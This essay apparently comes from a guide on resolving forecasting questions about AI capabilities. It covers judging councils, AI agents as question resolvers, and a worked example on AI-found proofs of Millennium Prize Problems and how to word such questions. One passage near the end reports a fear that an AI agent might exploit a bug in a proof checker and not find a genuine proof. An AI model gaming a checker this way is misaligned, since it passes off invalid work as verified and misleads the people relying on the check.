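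The council could have avoided that error by waiting a month. Judges who meet well after the deadline can have an advantage over forecasters, because by then companies have published old results and other people have tried similar tasks. If a program learned superhuman Othello in 2022 on a computer from 2019, there would be little doubt that this was possible in 2020. A council could also include employees of the leading laboratories, who know about unreleased systems. The 2019 rules would have let them vote without revealing what they knew, but other members couldn't have checked whether loyalty to an employer had influenced the vote.

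Waiting doesn't help if a laboratory keeps its result secret and nobody else works on anything comparable. No voting procedure can supply the missing evidence, so the critic is right on this point. The objection is strongest for unprecedented tasks and weakest for tasks like Othello, because programs have already mastered similar games.

The effect on incentives can be estimated with Metaculus' Baseline score. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, which always scores zero, and careful research makes her 90% sure that the capability exists. If the resolution is always correct, she should enter 90% and can expect about 53 points. If the judges are wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the probability of a Yes is

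0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and her expected score falls to 32 points. A modest error rate among the judges has removed 40% of the reward for her research. The judges have even less reason to work hard, since a symbolic fee is the same for a good verdict as for a bad one.

A sponsor can improve both incentives by commissioning real attempts at a random sample of the questions after the council votes. A success would show that any judge who voted No was wrong. A failure would be weaker evidence against a Yes vote, for the reasons given above, but a judge whose Yes votes were repeatedly followed by failed attempts would lose credibility. The council should also vote without seeing the forecasts, because judges who saw them might copy the market price, and traders would then be betting on their own consensus.

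### Can AI judge more consistently?

Panels are slow, and their members may give different verdicts on similar questions. AI systems can resolve far more questions. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to generate 1,499 questions about world events in late 2025 and to resolve them in January 2026. Three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie if they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found four errors. The researchers estimated an overall error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. People working with AI assistance needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, so the whole set would take them about 325 hours.

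The agents disagreed on only 131 questions, or 8.7%, but some of their agreement came from sharing the same instructions. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the differently prompted agent at least 100 times. Adding more identical agents would increase a panel's apparent agreement without making it much more accurate.

The Gemini agents' mistakes are a bad sign for questions about tasks that nobody has attempted. The agents had particular trouble establishing that something obscure had *not* happened. They got a question about new US sanctions wrong because they treated a lack of search results as proof that there were no new sanctions. They were also reluctant to cancel questions, and without the tiebreaker they wouldn't have canceled any. If a question is void when nobody tries the task, the resolver has to establish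 that there was no attempt and then cancel the question.

Judging a counterfactual is also more like forecasting than looking up an answer, and AI forecasters can be consistently wrong. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 made eight separate forecasts on each of 200 questions that had been hard for another model. For 89 of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. A council of eight copies of that agent would have agreed on the wrong answer to each of those 89 questions.

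Forecasters on Metaculus give a 70% chance that AI will resolve the site's binary questions by 2030 (*By what year will AI resolve binary questions on Metaculus?*, 2023). The question has already resolved No for 2025, even though the agents built by Bosse and colleagues were about 95% accurate at resolving questions only weeks into 2026. Whether Metaculus lets AI resolve its questions depends on its policies as well as on AI's ability.

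AI may be more useful for making attempts than for judging them. A coding agent could probably write an Othello program using AlphaZero's published method, train it within a budget that was realistic in 2020, and test it against the strongest existing programs. If the program won, that would settle the question without a council.

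## A worked example: will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. At the start of 2026, the only one with a solution was the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved. By December 2026, AI had helped solve two more. Whether a question about AI solving one of the problems resolves Yes still depends on its wording, even though each problem has an official description and a respected institute judges the solutions.

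### The prize rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* lists three conditions that a solution must meet before the institute will consider it:

- A "Qualifying Outlet" has published it. This normally means a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

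The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) adds several more steps. The institute decides whether a solution has gained general acceptance, and then whether it merits detailed consideration. If it does, a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, examines the solution and reports within "a reasonable time". The institute can still award nothing, for example because it can't settle who deserves the credit. It gives no reasons and normally keeps its deliberations private for 50 years.

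The prize goes to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs, so a question about AI winning it has to mean a prize for a solution that AI found. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize for its solution, but nobody has to claim it. The institute accepts no submissions because it expects to notice any plausible solution itself. If OpenAI never sends its proof to a journal, however, the two-year wait may never begin.

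The institute can relax its requirements for the outlet if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Even if it dropped all of them and counted OpenAI's September 8, 2026 announcement as publication, its current rules would bar a prize for an AI solution before September 8, 2028. The only prize awarded so far, which Perelman declined, took much longer. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, more than seven years passed between his posting of the proof in 2002 and the award in 2010.

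### What AI had solved by December 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one is enough. Proving A or B would establish that smooth flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would establish that some break down.

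OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found it 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) cites an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity.

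In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. Scientific American noted that this solves the problem as written, but many experts imagine the problem without such a force and might call the solution a loophole. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University removed this objection with a proof that needs no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their use of AI as heavy. Their proof also has a Lean version.

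Credit for the September result is in dispute. OpenAI began its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumor that it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen the route through an outside force, and that he knew of almost nobody else working on it. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company's announcement did not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. But according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster wants the key ideas credited to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the approach over several years.

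Also on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

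### Four versions of the question

Four versions of the question could be titled "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?", and their answers differ given these results.

| What a Yes requires | Answer on December 5, 2026 | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The institute awards a prize for a solution that AI found | Not yet | Publication, the two-year wait, acceptance and credit |
| A solution that AI found passes a proof checker | Yes | Whether the formal statement matches the official problem |
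| AI solves a problem without human mathematical input | Disputed | What counts as input |
| AI gives substantial help with a solution | Yes | What counts as substantial |

The same proofs resolve the proof-checker version as Yes but win no award in the prize version. This difference is due entirely to the institute's procedure, and the two-year wait alone is enough to cause it. The wait is a distractor for anyone who wants to know what AI can do, because it doesn't make a proof any better.

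The version without human input is harder to settle. OpenAI's staff gave separate groups of agents different forms of the problem. They also gave the agents easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. When the agents solved that one, the staff moved agents over from other Millennium Prize Problems and showed them the solution. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to combine each group's most useful insights and pass them on. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results.

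OpenAI's account supports a Yes if "mathematical input" means an idea that appears in the proof, but the answer is No if it includes choosing a useful problem to solve first. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. The Riemann proof is a weaker candidate because it came from months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarized in Torres's *No. 035* (2026).

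A ban on human input also introduces a distractor. Mathematicians working with AI will often solve a problem before AI could solve it alone, and then AI working alone can no longer be the first to solve it. Only six problems remained at the start of 2026, so each joint success noticeably reduces the chance of an independent one, however good the models become.

### Questions that people asked

Forecasters had been trading on similar questions for years. *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* required at least two reputable papers by the end of June 2025, and it resolved No on July 1, according to Manifold. Its list of the six open problems left out P versus NP and included "the Diophantine Equation", which isn't one of them. These errors didn't affect the resolution, but an AI solution to P versus NP would have caused a dispute over whether it counted. On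 Metaculus, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, set the same deadline, and the community gave Yes a 1% chance in November 2024.

No settlement is known for the questions with later deadlines, but their wording determines what the 2026 results mean for them:

- *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* doesn't require recognition by the institute, so it has the clearest case for a Yes.
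- *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the institute has accepted, and allows no mathematical insights from people. The institute takes no submissions, so only a journal can produce a Yes.
- Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* rules out any human assistance during the solution process. OpenAI's steering of its agents would probably disqualify its proof.
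- *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* stood at 84% in October 2025. A trader asked whether human work with significant AI help would count, which is what Buckmaster and Alpöge produced a year later.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) includes two of these obstacles, since it requires the AI to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. OpenAI announced its solution less than three months later. The forecasters may still be right about the question they answered, but anyone who read 2035 as the date when AI would be able to solve such a problem was wrong by nine years.

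### Writing the question

Suppose that in January 2026 a foundation that supports mathematics has to choose between paying for computing time and paying salaries. It wants to know whether AI, guided by a few mathematicians, will be able to find a complete solution to one of the hardest open problems by the end of 2027. The question's writer should state this purpose in the background section.

Next, the writer lists everything that has to happen between AI gaining the capability and the question resolving Yes. For the prize version, someone with enough money has to choose one of the problems and find a solution. They have to release it, write it up in a form that referees can read, and get it into a suitable journal. Two years have to pass, mathematicians have to accept the solution, and the institute has to appoint a committee, agree on the credit and make the award. Someone also has to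 establish how much of the work AI did.

The writer removes the journal, waiting period and award requirements because they don't matter to the foundation. The foundation does need to know how much mathematicians contribute, since this affects how many it should hire, but disputes about their role could delay resolution of the whole question. The writer therefore moves this part to a separate question. The writer keeps the requirement that an attempt be made, because the problems are so famous that a capable laboratory is likely to try, and judging hypothetical attempts would take more effort than it is worth.

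Removing the institute leaves the question without a judge of correctness. A proof checker can take its place, with a panel in reserve in case nobody produces a formal proof. The draft might read:

- The question resolves Yes if anyone publicly releases, by December 31, 2027, a complete solution to one of the six problems that were open on January 1, 2026. The institute's official description determines what counts as a solution.
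- An AI system must have produced the main argument. People may choose the problem, guide the system and suggest ideas.
- Two independently written proof checkers must accept a formal version by March 31, 2028, and a specialist with no stake in the result must confirm that it states the official problem.
- If there is no formal version, or if AI's role is unclear, three specialists named in advance decide by majority by June 30, 2028. A named mathematical society replaces any who drop out.
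- Neither journal publication nor recognition by the institute is necessary.

The last task is to test the draft on odd cases. Several came up in 2026, but a careful writer could have thought of them in January.

| Odd case | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| The solution satisfies the official description by a route that many experts consider a loophole | Counts |
| AI improves a partial result but doesn't solve the problem | Doesn't count |
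| A counterexample removes a special case and leaves the rest of the problem open | Doesn't count |
| A person finds the proof and AI only translates it into Lean | Doesn't count |
| The solution comes out on December 30, 2027 and the checkers finish in January | Counts |
| A bug makes one proof checker accept a false proof | Doesn't count if the other checker rejects it |
| The solver declines the prize, as Perelman did | Counts |

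Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. A question about "major progress" would have needed a judge to decide whether this partial result was enough.

The translation case nearly arose too. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If the draft had been correct and a model had put it into Lean, a question that required only an AI-written Lean proof would have resolved yes, even though Masullo made the discovery.

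Requiring two checkers is reasonable because people found a number of bugs in Lean's core and in other proof checkers during 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Some feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, although Breitner had seen no agent do so unless someone asked it to. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used several checkers written in different programming languages. They also used two tools to confirm that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis.

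The draft would have resolved Yes by November 21, 2026, when the communities certified the Riemann proof. Nobody would have needed to settle who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes.

The separate question about human input needs a test that someone can apply. It could require the developer to release its prompts, and resolve No if any prompt contains a mathematical idea that came from neither the published literature nor the system itself. A developer might agree to this, since OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. If a developer kept its prompts secret, the question would have to resolve as ambiguous, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the main question.

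### Forecasting the prize

A forecaster usually has to answer a question as written. Suppose the question, posed in December 2026, is whether the institute will award a prize for a solution that AI found by the end of 2030. The capability is no longer in doubt, so the forecast depends entirely on what the institute and the proofs' authors do.

The first sign to look for is publication of one of the solutions in a suitable outlet by the end of 2028, which would leave time for the two-year wait in the rules. Tao ranks the new results by how well mathematicians have digested them. He calls the unforced Navier–Stokes paper "technically human-readable" but thinks it needs more work, and he puts the Riemann proof last. Torres quotes Alpöge's explanation that written versions of that proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no journal could referee in the usual way. The Riemann proof, the most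 famous of the three results, is therefore likely to be the last to qualify.

The forecaster then estimates each step, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Step | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable outlet publishes a solution at least two years before the deadline | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The institute finds that mathematicians generally accept it | 0.60 | 0.85 |
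| The committee finishes and the institute makes an award | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The question's resolver treats the solution as AI's work | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All four | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Allowing five more years quadruples the probability without any change in what AI can do. Perelman's case supports the later date, since a seven-year wait like his, starting in September 2026, would end in September 2033. The last step doesn't become more likely with time, because it depends on the question's wording. The institute gives prizes to people, and Buckmaster and Alpöge have a paper, so their proof may well be the first to win. Before betting, a forecaster should ask the question's author whether that would count as a prize for AI's work.

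The most uncertain step is acceptance. Mathematicians spent years checking Perelman's proof by hand, and a computer-checked proof could shorten this step. In a November 20 post that Torres cites, the Quanta Magazine journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept the Riemann proof before anyone understood it, if the code passed the checks.

The Clay Mathematics Institute seems to want more than a correct proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) acknowledges that the Riemann proof has passed formal verification but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It bases the prize rules on both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The Association for Human Mathematics goes further. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can claim to understand the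 proof or take responsibility for it. The group also doubted that anyone could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered that doubt a few hours later, but formal verification can't resolve the objection about understanding. A forecaster should therefore give the Riemann proof a much lower chance of acceptance by 2030 than the Navier–Stokes proofs.

Forecasters can check these estimates against similar questions. If two questions differ in one feature, such as whether a journal must publish the proof, the gap between their prices shows how much traders think that feature matters. If the only difference is that one question drops a condition, its probability is an upper limit for the other's. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* covered a solution by anyone and stood at 58% in January 2025. A forecaster who gave AI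 a higher chance than that, with the same deadline and standard of proof, also disagreed with the community about the chance of any solution.

But a gap can also be noise. In July 2025, two Manifold markets had the title *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, except that one capitalized "Artificial Intelligence". The capitalized one gave 55% to the years 2025–2029, and the other gave 31%. If one of them had required a journal paper, a forecaster might have concluded that this requirement explained the 24-point difference. Both markets had little trading. Before interpreting a gap, a forecaster should check how much money is behind each price and whether similar pairs show gaps of the same size.

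### Measuring whether a question informs

The writer can also estimate how much each version would tell the foundation, using the measure from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* study, the expected share of uncertainty that an answer removes. Suppose the foundation thought in January 2026 that there was a 40% chance of the capability existing by the end of 2027. With invented but plausible figures for the four versions, the results are:

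| Version | Chance of a Yes if the capability exists | Chance of a Yes if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize by the end of 2031 | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Proof checker by the end of 2027 | 70% | 1% | 48% |
| No human input by the end of 2027 | 30% | 0% | 18% |
| Substantial help by the end of 2027 | 90% | 25% | 34% |

The proof-checker version is more than five times as informative as the prize version and resolves about four years sooner. If the prize version's deadline were the end of 2027, it would resolve No whether or not the capability existed, because a solution found in 2026 or 2027 couldn't complete the two-year wait in time. The version about substantial help does fairly well, but a Yes would be weak evidence because mathematicians might supply the main ideas.

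By this measure, the study's expert-derived questions were about nine times as informative as popular platform questions (*p* = .025). If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 40.

This is encouraging evidence that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions, even with only eight forecasters. But the forecasters estimated how much they would change their minds, and people may react differently when they learn the answer. The study measured how informative the questions were about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so the factor of nine may not carry over to questions about mathematics. The platform questions were also easier to outperform because they were popular questions that nobody had chosen for how informative they were about extinction.

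The measure also depends on what a person already believes. In January 2026, the proof-checker version would have removed nearly half of the foundation's uncertainty. By December, AI had found the proofs, so the foundation could learn nothing more from any of the four versions about whether AI was able to find them.
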